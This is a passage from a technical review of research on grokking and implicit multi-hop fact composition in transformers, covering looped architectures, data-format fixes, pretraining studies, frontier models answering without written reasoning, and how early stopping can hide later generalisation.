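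Kohli and colleagues suggest that the standard model also fails because the bridge entity appears too late. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity for OOD queries became readable only from layer 7, which leaves too little depth for a second lookup. Wang and colleagues found it after layer 5, so the delay may vary between training runs. A late bridge also cannot explain why the model fails on (Barack, wife, brother), because that query begins with a well-practised fact and its bridge is available in time.

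### When looping is not enough

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave looped transformers a harder test, using two graphs that shared 50 relations but no entities. Each graph had 500 entities with 10 outgoing facts apiece. The model trained on all 10,000 atomic facts but only on compositions from the first graph, and the OOD queries tested compositions from the second.

Unlike Michelle in the standard split, no entity in the second graph has ever been a bridge in training.

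After 3,000 epochs, a two-loop transformer scored 71.1% on ID queries and 8.3% on OOD queries. After one loop, the model recalled every atomic fact and assigned the right bridge entity a probability of essentially 1, so missing facts were not the problem. But the vector encoding the bridge had a cosine similarity with the bridge's own embedding of only 0.33 on ID queries and 0.27 on OOD queries. The second loop therefore received a vector that decodes as Michelle but does not much resemble the embedding of the "Michelle" token, from which the model had learned facts about her.

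Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without any retraining. Between the two loops, they replaced the state h at the first relation with

(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the rescaled embedding of whichever entity h decodes to. At α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%. The change adds no facts and alters no weights, so the model could already retrieve the second fact once it received the bridge in a familiar form.

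This might also explain why Kaiyu He and colleagues' looped models could not at first use newly added facts in the second hop. Applying the same replacement to those models would be an easy way to test this.

Plain looping has so far succeeded only where compositions were plentiful and few of the facts were OOD:

| Looped or shared-layer model | φ | OOD share of atomic facts | Result on OOD queries |
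|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu He and colleagues | 18 | 5%, same graph | Reliable after about 1 million steps |
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | 5%, same graph | Learned slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | 5%, same graph | Learned after ID queries |
| Zhang and Chen | 4 | 50%, separate graph | At most 7.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | 50%, separate graph | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | 50%, separate graph | At most 1.2% |

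The successes and failures differ in the ratio φ, the OOD share and whether the OOD entities had ever been bridges, so we can't tell from the table which of these matters most. Zhang and Chen varied the ratio alone. When they trained on answers only, raising φ from 2 to 4 increased their looped model's ID accuracy from about 20% to 100% but barely changed its OOD accuracy. Nobody has yet run the two-graph test at φ = 7 or above.

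### Passing the bridge on as a token

Fu and colleagues built the correction into the architecture. After each loop except the last, their DiscoLoop model converts the state at every position into a mixture of token embeddings,

Φ(h) = Σ pᵥ(h)eᵥ

where pᵥ(h) is the probability that h assigns to token v, and eᵥ is that token's embedding. The model adds a rescaled copy of Φ(h) to h before the next loop. If h decodes confidently as Michelle, Φ(h) is almost exactly her embedding.

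Reported accuracy was nearly perfect on both kinds of query in the two-graph test, and both passed 80% at around epoch 500. Out-of-distribution accuracy was about 95% on English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie".

Zhang and Chen could not reproduce this. They trained DiscoLoop 32 times, varying the data format, position encoding, learning rate and weight decay, and OOD accuracy stayed near zero in every run. They attribute the failure to the first loop memorising the answers to the training compositions. DiscoLoop decodes the state at every position, including the last, so it passed each memorised answer to the second loop, which copied it. When they replaced the decoded answer with a wrong entity, the model output that entity for 99% of the training compositions.

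Zhang and Chen then removed the decoded embedding at the answer position and kept it everywhere else. OOD accuracy reached 97% in one run and 100% in another. This supports the idea behind DiscoLoop but shows that the published design can fail. Fu and colleagues do not give the model size or training settings for this task. Zhang and Chen could not identify what had prevented copying in the original runs.

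Zhang and Chen designed their own looped models, called Baton, to rule out such copying. A Baton model writes the decoded bridge into a separate slot that only later positions can read. Two of the three versions answered almost all OOD queries correctly when trained to predict only the final answer. In one of these, they then filled the slot with the undecoded state, scaled to the usual length of an embedding. OOD accuracy was at most 3%, even though the model still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the queries. Composition can therefore depend on the form in which the second loop receives the bridge.

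The fix was less durable when the model had to predict every token in each sentence, as language models do. The best version's OOD accuracy then peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%, although the model still recalled both facts. In follow-up runs, accuracy declined similarly with lower weight decay, a constant learning rate or different AdamW settings.

### Showing each fact in the second-hop position

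Venuto and Venuto left the standard architecture alone and added a second format for atomic facts. The table shows how it lines up with a composition:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary atomic fact | Michelle | brother | | Craig |
| Composition | Barack | wife | home town | Chicago |
| Atomic fact in the added format | placeholder | Michelle | brother | Craig |

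In a composition, the model works out the bridge entity at position 2 and combines it with the relation at position 3. The added format puts the bridge's own token at position 2. It adds no new facts and contains no compositions. The model still trains on every fact in the ordinary format. On the small graph, the added format contributes 4,000 examples on top of about 52,000, an increase of 8%.

The main experiments used this small graph of 200 entities, with φ = 12.6. OOD accuracy rose late, as in other grokking runs, and eventually became perfect. In three further experiments, Venuto and Venuto removed one part of the training data at a time. They repeated two of these on the full graph of 2,000 entities:

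| Training data | OOD accuracy, 200 entities | OOD accuracy, 2,000 entities |
|---|---|---|
| All facts in the added format | Complete | Rising but incomplete when training ended |
| Only OOD facts in the added format | Fails | Fails |
| All ID facts and some OOD facts in the added format | Partial | No generalisation |
| All facts in the added format, but no compositions | Fails, as does ID | Not run |

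The full-scale results are weaker evidence, because the model made far fewer passes over the larger dataset. Venuto and Venuto expect that the full-scale model would have reached the same accuracy with longer training, but they lacked the computing power to check. They also say that the failure with partial exposure may have been only a delay.

Chang and colleagues' idea of coverage could explain why showing only the OOD facts in the added format is not enough. With ID facts in that format, (placeholder, Michelle) and (Barack, wife) both lead to Chicago in the training data when "home town" follows. At φ = 12.6, the two fragments share about 13 such relations, which is strong evidence that they are interchangeable. The training data also include (placeholder, Michelle, brother), which leads to Craig, so the model can answer (Barack, wife, brother) by replacing one fragment with the other.

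If only OOD facts appear in the added format, the two fragments never occur with the same second relation, and nothing in the compositions connects them. Removing the compositions also breaks the connection. If only some OOD facts appear in the added format, the model should succeed on queries that end with those facts and fail on the rest. This matches the results on the small graph, although Venuto and Venuto do not report which queries succeeded under partial exposure. Breaking down the results by second fact would test the explanation directly.

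If it is right, the added format works by bringing the OOD queries within the training data's coverage. Venuto and Venuto describe the result as the transfer of a compositional rule to OOD facts, which is fair in that the model never saw those facts in a composition. But the result does not show that the model can compose a fact it has seen only in the ordinary format, and the partial-exposure experiment suggests that it can't.

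### The identity bridge

Lin and colleagues' identity bridge also changes only the data, adding an example such as Michelle → Michelle for every bridge entity. It is motivated by a mismatch similar to the one Fu and colleagues found in looped models. Training a model on (Barack, wife) → Michelle and (Michelle, born in) → 1964 does not require it to represent Michelle the same way as an answer and as an input. Lin and colleagues checked this in a model trained without identity examples by replacing the bridge entity in a single-fact query with the state produced by the first hop. The model failed completely to give the second fact. In another experiment, they kept only some of the identity examples, and OOD accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept.

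They nevertheless conclude that the method teaches the model a shortcut from the first entity to the answer. The mathematics is clearest in their one-layer network, which has a matrix W with one row for each input token and one column for each possible answer. The score of an answer y is

score(y) = Σ W[x, y]

summed over the tokens x in the query. Training by gradient descent favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. In practice, this favours rows that reuse each other's patterns.

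With the identity example, the row for "Michelle" must give high scores to both Michelle and 1964. The row for "Barack" only has to give a high score to Michelle, but reusing the pattern in Michelle's row keeps the network's norm smaller than creating a new one would, so Barack's row also gives a high score to 1964. Without the identity example, Michelle's row only has to give a high score to 1964 and Barack's only to Michelle, so there is no common pattern to reuse. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation per hop and enough entities, the network with the smallest norm answers every two-hop query correctly if training includes identity examples and gets every one wrong if it doesn't.

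The proof does not cover graphs with many branches, where accuracy fell in practice. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the state after (Barack, wife) closer to the state for "Michelle", which might mean the model had begun to compose in two steps. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the states, so it is only suggestive.

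Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their small graph, where 20 relations can occur in either hop. As in the original method, they removed all compositions. Training accuracy was nearly perfect, but ID and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. They adapted the method to a different dataset rather than replicating it exactly, but the result fits the shortcut explanation, because a direct link from "Barack" to an answer is of little use when 400 chains start from him. They did not test identity examples alongside compositions. That combination might help an existing two-hop circuit by making Michelle as an answer better match Michelle as an input.

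### Chains of more than two facts

Longer chains are much more demanding for a standard transformer, even when every fact has appeared in other compositions. According to a summary by Kohli and colleagues, *Language Models Can Learn Implicit Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly. The layer requirement makes sense because these models retrieved the intermediate entities in order, each in a deeper layer than the last.

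The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with the number of hops. The standard graph has 800,000 two-hop chains, 16 million three-hop chains and 320 million four-hop chains. Showing the model the same share of them would take 20 times as many examples for each extra hop.

Yao and colleagues found that a curriculum of short chains followed by longer ones partly reduced the data requirement. Kohli and colleagues also used a curriculum to train their looped models, starting with atomic facts and two-hop chains and adding the next length whenever accuracy on held-out chains reached 95%. Their graph had 200 entities with 10 facts each, and they generated 15,000 chains of each length, which is three quarters of all possible two-hop chains but less than 1% of the four-hop ones.

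One looped model took over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops. It then reached 19 hops with very few additional steps, and each of the next three lengths took fewer than 8,000 steps. Most of the training time went into learning to chain facts at all. Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers were trained on the same curriculum, but they learned shorter chains than looped models that did the same amount of computation.

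Looped models could also answer chains longer than any in training if they ran for more loops:

| Loops in training | Longest chains learned in training | Longest chains answered with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

The eight-loop model had trained on longer chains than the six-loop model, which could account for its advantage. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained both on chains of up to 12 hops. The six-loop model then reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model 19, so the number of loops in training matters even when the training chains are the same length.

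Too many loops made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. The right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so fewer unnecessary loops were enough to make their answers wrong. The lead shrank more slowly in a model trained with a random number of loops for each batch, usually between two and eight. Kohli and colleagues also proposed a rule that ends the loops once the answer probabilities have nearly stopped changing and the model is reasonably confident. A rule based only on change often ended the loops too early, while the model was still uncertain.

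An earlier version of this experiment had seemed far more successful, with models trained on up to 40 hops answering chains of 80, but causal patching showed that the last few relations largely determined the answer. In a random graph, two chains that reach the same entity stay together as long as they follow the same relations, so many starting points lead to the same entity. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by having each relation send different entities to different destinations, so chains that follow the same relations from different starting points never merge.

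These long chains used facts that had appeared in other training chains, so they do not test composition over facts seen only singly. Fu and colleagues tested this for three hops, using their two graphs. DiscoLoop answered about 65% of the OOD queries, while plain looped and standard transformers stayed near zero. A mismatch at each of the two bridges in a three-hop chain would cause this pattern.

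### Separate layers or data exposure

OOD composition began to work when Kohli and colleagues changed only the architecture, and also when Venuto and Venuto changed only the data. Changing one factor can therefore be enough with the other at its usual setting, but neither experiment shows that the factor it changed is the sole cause.

The October result shows that a transformer with separate layers can compose facts that it has never seen in a composition, which Wang and colleagues and Kaiyu He and colleagues both came close to denying. But with the original training data, no standard transformer in these studies has learned to use an OOD fact in the second hop, however long it trained. Looped models have learned to do so from the same kind of data.

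The result is also consistent with the storage explanation, because the added format may have led the model to store second copies of the OOD facts in its upper layers. Zhang and colleagues successfully trained those layers directly, which is good evidence that the layers can hold such copies.

The usual training set never shows OOD facts in a form that connects them to the second hop, as those who emphasise data exposure point out. But the looped models trained by Kohli and colleagues succeeded without such exposure, so the task does not require it. Their success is also stronger evidence of a reusable rule than success with the added format, because their OOD queries lay outside the coverage of the training data, while the added format appears to bring such queries inside it. The two-graph tests show that looping is not a complete solution either.

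Someone repairing a model can add the format easily and without changing the architecture, but they must know where the second hop will occur in the input, and they probably need an extra example for every fact the model may have to compose. A looped model avoids both requirements, but it may need many compositions or a mechanism that passes the bridge on as an embedding.

Tracing the circuit in Venuto and Venuto's successful model would help show what the added format does. If the upper layers can retrieve Craig from only a state for Michelle and the relation "brother", the new data have created the missing copies. If they can't, the model composes in a different way, and the storage explanation would need revising.

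## Evidence from natural text and large language models

The controlled studies trained models on short, artificial examples, repeated many times. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text and see most of it about once. Grokking and the ability to chain facts without writing out the steps could occur separately in these models, so researchers have to look for the first in training curves and the second in the trained model's answers.

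### Adding facts to a Wikipedia question set

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Roman Abramov and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tried to produce grokking with real-world facts. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The dataset's inferred-to-atomic ratio φ is only about 0.5. An eight-layer transformer trained on the original comparison questions reached 100% training accuracy but showed no late rise in OOD accuracy.

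They then used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to generate more facts and questions:

- **Comparison questions** ask, for example, whether two places are in the same country. The training set grew from 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, which raised φ to 8.
- **Composition questions** chain facts, as in asking for the nationality of someone's father. This set grew from 200 atomic and 100 inferred facts to 800 and 5,000, which raised φ to 6.25.

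The abstract reports 95 to 100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That range applies only to comparison questions, and only when the facts are short triplets such as (Louvre Museum, country, France). The full results for triplets are:

| Task | Original data, OOD | Added facts, ID | Added facts, OOD | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| Composition | 3% | 93% | 7% | 32% |

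Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on invented facts, where a standard transformer eventually compared OOD entities correctly but never composed OOD facts. Averaged over the two tasks, the small model's OOD accuracy was 52%, below o1-mini's 60%. Training on full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of triplets was slower, and the added data brought only modest OOD gains.

The fairest baseline is the same transformer trained on the original data, but the added data both raised φ and supplied over a hundred times as many comparison questions, so either change could have helped. The comparison with GPT-4o (87% on comparison questions) and o1-mini provides little evidence about grokking. The small model had trained on thousands of questions of this exact type, and the larger models were trained on so much of Wikipedia that, as Abramov and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear what would count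 as OOD for them.

The paper also claims that false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning, but its results don't test this. No experiment compares true additions with false ones, and the instructions for the comparison task specified real places and countries, though some of the generated facts may well have been wrong. The claim may be right, since a model can learn to chain facts whether or not they are true.

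The 96% is also somewhat doubtful because the paper describes its OOD questions in two ways. It defines them as questions whose facts never appeared in any training inference, which matches the strict definition used in the synthetic studies. But its description of the experiments requires only new combinations of entities and relations, which is closer to an ID test. The 7% on composition suggests that the strict definition applied to that task.

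The late rise on comparison questions shows that grokking can happen with real facts, but the training was still artificial. At a batch size of 512, the full 300,000 steps would take the model through the 9,000 comparison examples about 17,000 times.

### Why a single pass makes grokking hard to define

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Grokking, as defined for small runs, requires a training set that the model fits almost perfectly and a held-out set on which it still fails. Pretraining has neither in the usual form.

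If the model sees each passage only once, it predicts the text before learning from it, so the training loss already measures performance on new text and no gap can open between the two. Training accuracy also does not approach 100%, because nobody could predict every next word of ordinary prose. There is therefore no point of saturation from which to measure a delay in generalisation.

However, a model can see the same fact many times in a single pass over the text. Thousands of documents may state where a famous person was born, while an obscure person's birthplace appears once. The model could have memorised the first fact long before it trains on the second. Different skills also improve at different times, so average performance over all the text can change smoothly while one skill improves abruptly.

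Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining have to decide what to treat as the training set and the held-out set, and when the training set counts as learned. Their results depend heavily on these choices.

### Looking for delays during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss had fallen below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge.

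No jump appeared across the data as a whole. The researchers then grouped training passages by when the model memorised them, and test questions by when its answers became consistently right. They matched groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, test accuracy rose after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking.

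Such a gap was easier to find because they kept mainly the test questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and concentrated on passages that it had memorised early. Repeating the analysis with randomly matched groups would show how much of the delay comes from this selection. Their definition of memorisation is also loose. As Li and colleagues note, the loss on a passage can level off before the model has trained on it, and the passage then counts as memorised.

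They propose a progress measure that needs no test questions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks and a router sends each input through a few of them. After memorisation, the routes of different passages became more similar. The difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four domains, while training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently.

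These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. The measure may track generalisation as it happens, but it has not yet been shown to predict it.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning in that study makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the delays. They instead built a substitute for the missing held-out set. Their main model had 60 million parameters and trained on web text for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

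They tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They took the phrase that differs between the two sentences in each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version occurred word for word in the training text, they put the pair in an exposed group, which stands in for the training set. They put all other pairs in an unexposed group.

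For five grammatical rules, the unexposed group reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps later than the exposed group, depending on the rule and the seed. Muckatira and colleagues also divided the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. For each of the five rules, the real lag was significantly longer than the lags between the random groups in at least two seeds.

The lag is real, but exposure to the exact phrase may not cause it. A phrase is more likely to occur in the training text if its words are common, and a model learns common words sooner. The random divisions do not control for this. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had passed 80%. A better test would divide the pairs into groups with equally common words and count only phrases that had already occurred.

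The five rules don't show how common such lags are either. BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs. Muckatira and colleagues dropped 19 that the model learned too early, 27 on which it never reached 80%, and others that did not suit the method. They then excluded one of the remaining six because it showed no lag.

Whether the result counts as grokking depends partly on the definition. Reaching 80% is not saturation, and a lag between two rising curves is much weaker than a long plateau followed by a jump. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking, which seems right.

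### The compositionality gap

For chaining facts, the usual measure in large models is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2023. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe it as the share of two-hop questions on which a model knows both facts but fails to combine them. Restricted to the questions where both facts are known, this is

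gap = (both facts known, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts known)

Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 of 100 questions and answers 24 of those 60 correctly. Its gap is 36/60, or 60%. The other 40 questions don't count, because a wrong answer there could come from missing knowledge.

Press and colleagues found the gap in models of up to 175 billion parameters, according to Karmim and colleagues. Early studies of large models' internals also suggested that the second hop was the weak point. In Venuto and Venuto's summary of this work, larger models showed stronger signs of having identified the bridge entity but barely improved on the second hop.

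In 2024, Biran and colleagues found that models identified the bridge in early layers but performed the second lookup only later. When they took a state from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had previously failed. The patch runs the state through the earlier layers again, much as a looped transformer does. This result suggests that many failures happened because the second lookup began after the layers that could have done it.

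A model may correctly answer a multi-hop question about real people and places without combining the facts, a problem that invented graphs avoid. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "United States" because her name often appears near that country's in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have occurred together in training.

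After this filtering, the best models composed facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. One possible reason is that ordinary text often refers to countries indirectly, which would give models practice in working out which country is meant and then using facts about it. Models may get much less of this practice with years. Nobody has measured how often pretraining text refers indirectly to either.

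### Facts learned separately

Because the training data of large models is usually unknown, Balesni and colleagues taught them new facts. They invented 693 chains of the form "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o. The training data included the single facts for every chain, but the two-hop questions for only 450. For the other 243, each fact appeared in its own document and in 30 different wordings.

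The models then answered two-hop questions about those 243 chains. They did well when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy stayed at chance when they could not. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the right answers were no more probable than answers taken at random from other questions, so the loss showed no partial learning that the zero score had missed.

Composition worked better under other conditions:

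| Where the model got the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Above zero |
| Both in the prompt, with no fine-tuning | Above zero |
| First from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | About 20% |

Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence of composition. Balesni and colleagues point out that the name Russ then occurs shortly before Showing, so the model can learn a direct link between the two.

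The last row is the best evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined these facts with ones the model already knew, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No training text could have linked a fictional person to Scala's creator, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. The model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If these averages hold for typical questions, it composed about 20/65, or roughly 30%, of the pairs it knew, which leaves a compositionality gap of about 70%.

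They were surprised that one natural fact made such a difference. The two-hop experiments on invented graphs suggest an explanation. The new fact about Nadia is needed only in the first hop, where a standard transformer can learn to use facts it has seen only on their own. The second hop uses a fact about Scala, and pretraining text may have given the model practice at reaching Scala indirectly. When both facts are new, the model has had no such practice for the second hop, and this is where standard transformers fail.

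Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural. This is broader than their experiment supports, because the natural fact always came second in the chain. Teaching a model that a real person's spouse has an invented pet would test the other order. Judging by the results from small transformers, the model would usually fail to combine the two facts.

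In one of two attempted repairs, they also trained the first-hop facts into the earlier layers of Llama 3 and the second-hop facts into later ones, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Accuracy without written steps did not improve. The storage explanation may still hold, even though the second-hop facts were now in later layers. The model learned those facts from questions that named Hay, so the later layers may still have been unable to retrieve them when Hay was the output of a first hop. Zhang and colleagues' successful repair of a small transformer had supplied the facts in both the right layers and the right form.

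The second repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents Hay differently when it is the answer to a question than when it is the subject of one. Fu and colleagues later found direct evidence of such a mismatch in looped transformers.

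The experiment gave the models little practice at composing. Each chain had two atomic facts and at most one two-hop question, so φ was 0.5 for the demonstrated chains, the same as in the original Wikipedia question set. Raising φ might help models combine practised facts in new chains, but standard transformers trained on invented graphs still failed on OOD facts at φ = 18.

### Practice during pretraining

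To test whether fine-tuning comes too late to teach composition, Karmim and colleagues added two-hop text to pretraining. They used invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. Pretraining included single facts about everyone, but two-hop text about only some people, the exposed group. The rest were held out. They then fine-tuned the model on questions covering three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people.

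The table gives two-hop accuracy for GPT-2 Small. A triple is a fact in database form, without the wording of an ordinary sentence.

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that leave out the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| All of these, plus triples that name the bridge | 76% | 1% |

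Text that names the bridge did not help by itself. Such text states both steps, so the model never has to infer the bridge. This matters for ordinary pretraining because passages that connect two facts often name the entity they share.

The held-out failures do not come from missing knowledge. Some of the added text did reduce GPT-2's accuracy on single facts about held-out people, to as low as 37%. But a Llama-style model of similar size, trained with triples that left out the bridge, answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people and only 1% of two-hop questions.

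The 76% is harder to interpret. The people tested did not appear in the fine-tuning data, but they belonged to the group covered by the two-hop pretraining text. If that text stated the answers to their questions, the model could have recalled some answers instead of composing them. A cleaner test would leave particular combinations out of pretraining, as the ID test on the invented graph does. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% even for people covered by the two-hop text, so the practice did not carry over to longer chains.

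None of these nine kinds of added text extended composition to people who appeared only in single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to compositions during pretraining is necessary for implicit reasoning, but that is too general. Looped transformers have composed OOD facts without such exposure, and Venuto and Venuto's standard transformer did so after training on the single facts in an extra format.

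### Recent models without written steps

Tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how well large models compose. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a deliberately easy question with all the facts in the prompt. The question gives the birth years of three people, matches three others to them by birth year, and asks when one of the second three was born. Guessing among three years scores 33.3%, compared with 50% for two.

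Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that score. Changing the wording, answer format or architecture made no difference. The models only had to follow one link and read off a year, so forgotten facts cannot explain the failure. Two-hop reasoning therefore need not emerge from ordinary pretraining, even at this size.

Frontier models do far better. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow five or six hops in a lookup task without a chain of thought. The wider study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers used prompts and output-format restrictions to stop the models from writing reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly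 three minutes.

The lookup result is not directly comparable with the tests of stored facts. Following links through supplied data takes several steps, but the model doesn't have to retrieve each link from its weights. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, too, models combined facts more easily when the facts were in the prompt than when they had been learned separately.

In the most recent informal results, GPT-6 Astra manages roughly four or five hops over stored facts when one or more of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough limits rather than benchmark scores. Using rare facts makes it less likely that the model has seen the answer to the whole chain stated somewhere, but does not rule it out, and the model may still guess a likely answer from the type of question. *Omanic* (2026), a multi-hop benchmark, addresses such guessing by having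 its questions checked for wording that would let a model eliminate wrong options without reasoning.

A model may also use both methods at once. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Balesni and colleagues, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts that led directly to the answer. A correct answer from such a model doesn't show which method produced it.

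The older view that large models can hardly compose facts without written steps is therefore out of date, at least for the strongest models. But these frontier tests don't show that grokking produced the ability, because none of them followed the model through training to see whether it knew the facts long before it could combine them. A two-hop circuit can also form without delay, as it did on the invented graph at φ = 18, and pretraining text may give frequently mentioned facts at least as much practice as that graph did.

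To show that grokking was responsible, researchers would need a series of checkpoints and a searchable record of the training text. They could then look for chains where the model had long known each fact but still failed to combine them, and check that the combined answer had not appeared in the text before the model began to succeed. Zhang and Chen give another reason to test this directly. Most controlled two-hop studies train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token, so results from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

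## Deciding when to stop training and what a result shows

A model that fails a test of composition might have passed it after more training. How much the failure shows therefore depends on how long the model was trained and on whether the claim is about one finished set of weights, what a model can do after further training, or what an architecture can ever learn.

### A checkpoint, a fine-tuned model and an architecture

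A fixed checkpoint is the simplest case because its weights no longer change, so delayed generalisation cannot affect the score. The main uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and prompts. If a checkpoint correctly answers none of 200 randomly chosen queries, its accuracy on queries of that kind is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. This result does not carry over to later checkpoints, so a developer who continues training has to test again. For example, Wang and colleagues' transformer correctly answered few unseen in-distribution compositions when its training accuracy saturated, but nearly all of them later in the same run.

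Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to look for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Fine-tuning can also have a delay between fitting the examples and generalising. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, for example, looped transformers memorised new facts during fine-tuning but could not yet use them in the second hop. An evaluator who stops once the model has fitted the fine-tuning examples gets only a lower bound on what the model could do.

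Long fine-tuning may teach the model a new ability rather than reveal one it already had. The speed of learning helps to distinguish the two. After one of Kohli and colleagues' looped models had learned chains of up to 20 hops, as few as 50 training steps on 21-hop chains alone raised its accuracy on those chains above 90%. At 128 examples per step, that is 6,400 examples, so the model must already have had most of the skill. A useful control is to fine-tune an untrained copy of the network on the same data. If the copy learns just as quickly, the fine-tuning probably taught the ability.

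No single length of fine-tuning suits every task, since reported delays before generalisation range from none (two-hop composition at φ = 18) to most of a million steps (division modulo 97). A report of a negative result should include how long fine-tuning lasted and whether held-out accuracy was still rising when it ended.

The hardest claim to support is that an architecture cannot learn a task. One success refutes it, but no number of failed runs can prove it, because the runs may all have been too short or used the same unsuitable setting. The claim needs a proof, or at least a mechanism that predicts failure at any length of training. The storage explanation provides such a mechanism for standard transformers on the usual two-hop data, but not on all data, since Venuto and Venuto's standard transformer composed OOD facts after training on single facts in a second format.

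### Gains that ordinary validation data hide

Early stopping works only if the validation score tracks the ability that matters. Ordinary validation examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model can have a perfect validation score while still improving on new kinds of example.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, measured the effect of early stopping on COGS, a task in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The test set contains new combinations of familiar words and structures. The original COGS study had used ordinary validation data to decide when to stop training, and reported 35% test accuracy. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. Changes to the embedding scale, the learning rate and the form of the training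 labels brought it to 81%.

The original patience rule checked the model every 500 steps and stopped training after five checks without improvement. Since almost any reasonable model reaches nearly 100% on the ordinary validation set, there was almost no improvement left to detect. In some runs, the rule selected a checkpoint with less than half the test accuracy that the model eventually reached. It also made the results erratic. For example, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original code reduced test accuracy to 2.5%.

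Csordás and colleagues also credit longer training for a gain on PCFG, a task that involves carrying out operations on lists. Accuracy on longer inputs rose from 50% after 25 epochs to 65% after about 237, but they had also changed how they scaled the embeddings. With the scaling used by the original study's software, their long runs averaged only 47% and varied widely. The COGS result is better evidence of the effect of longer training, because only the stopping rule changed.

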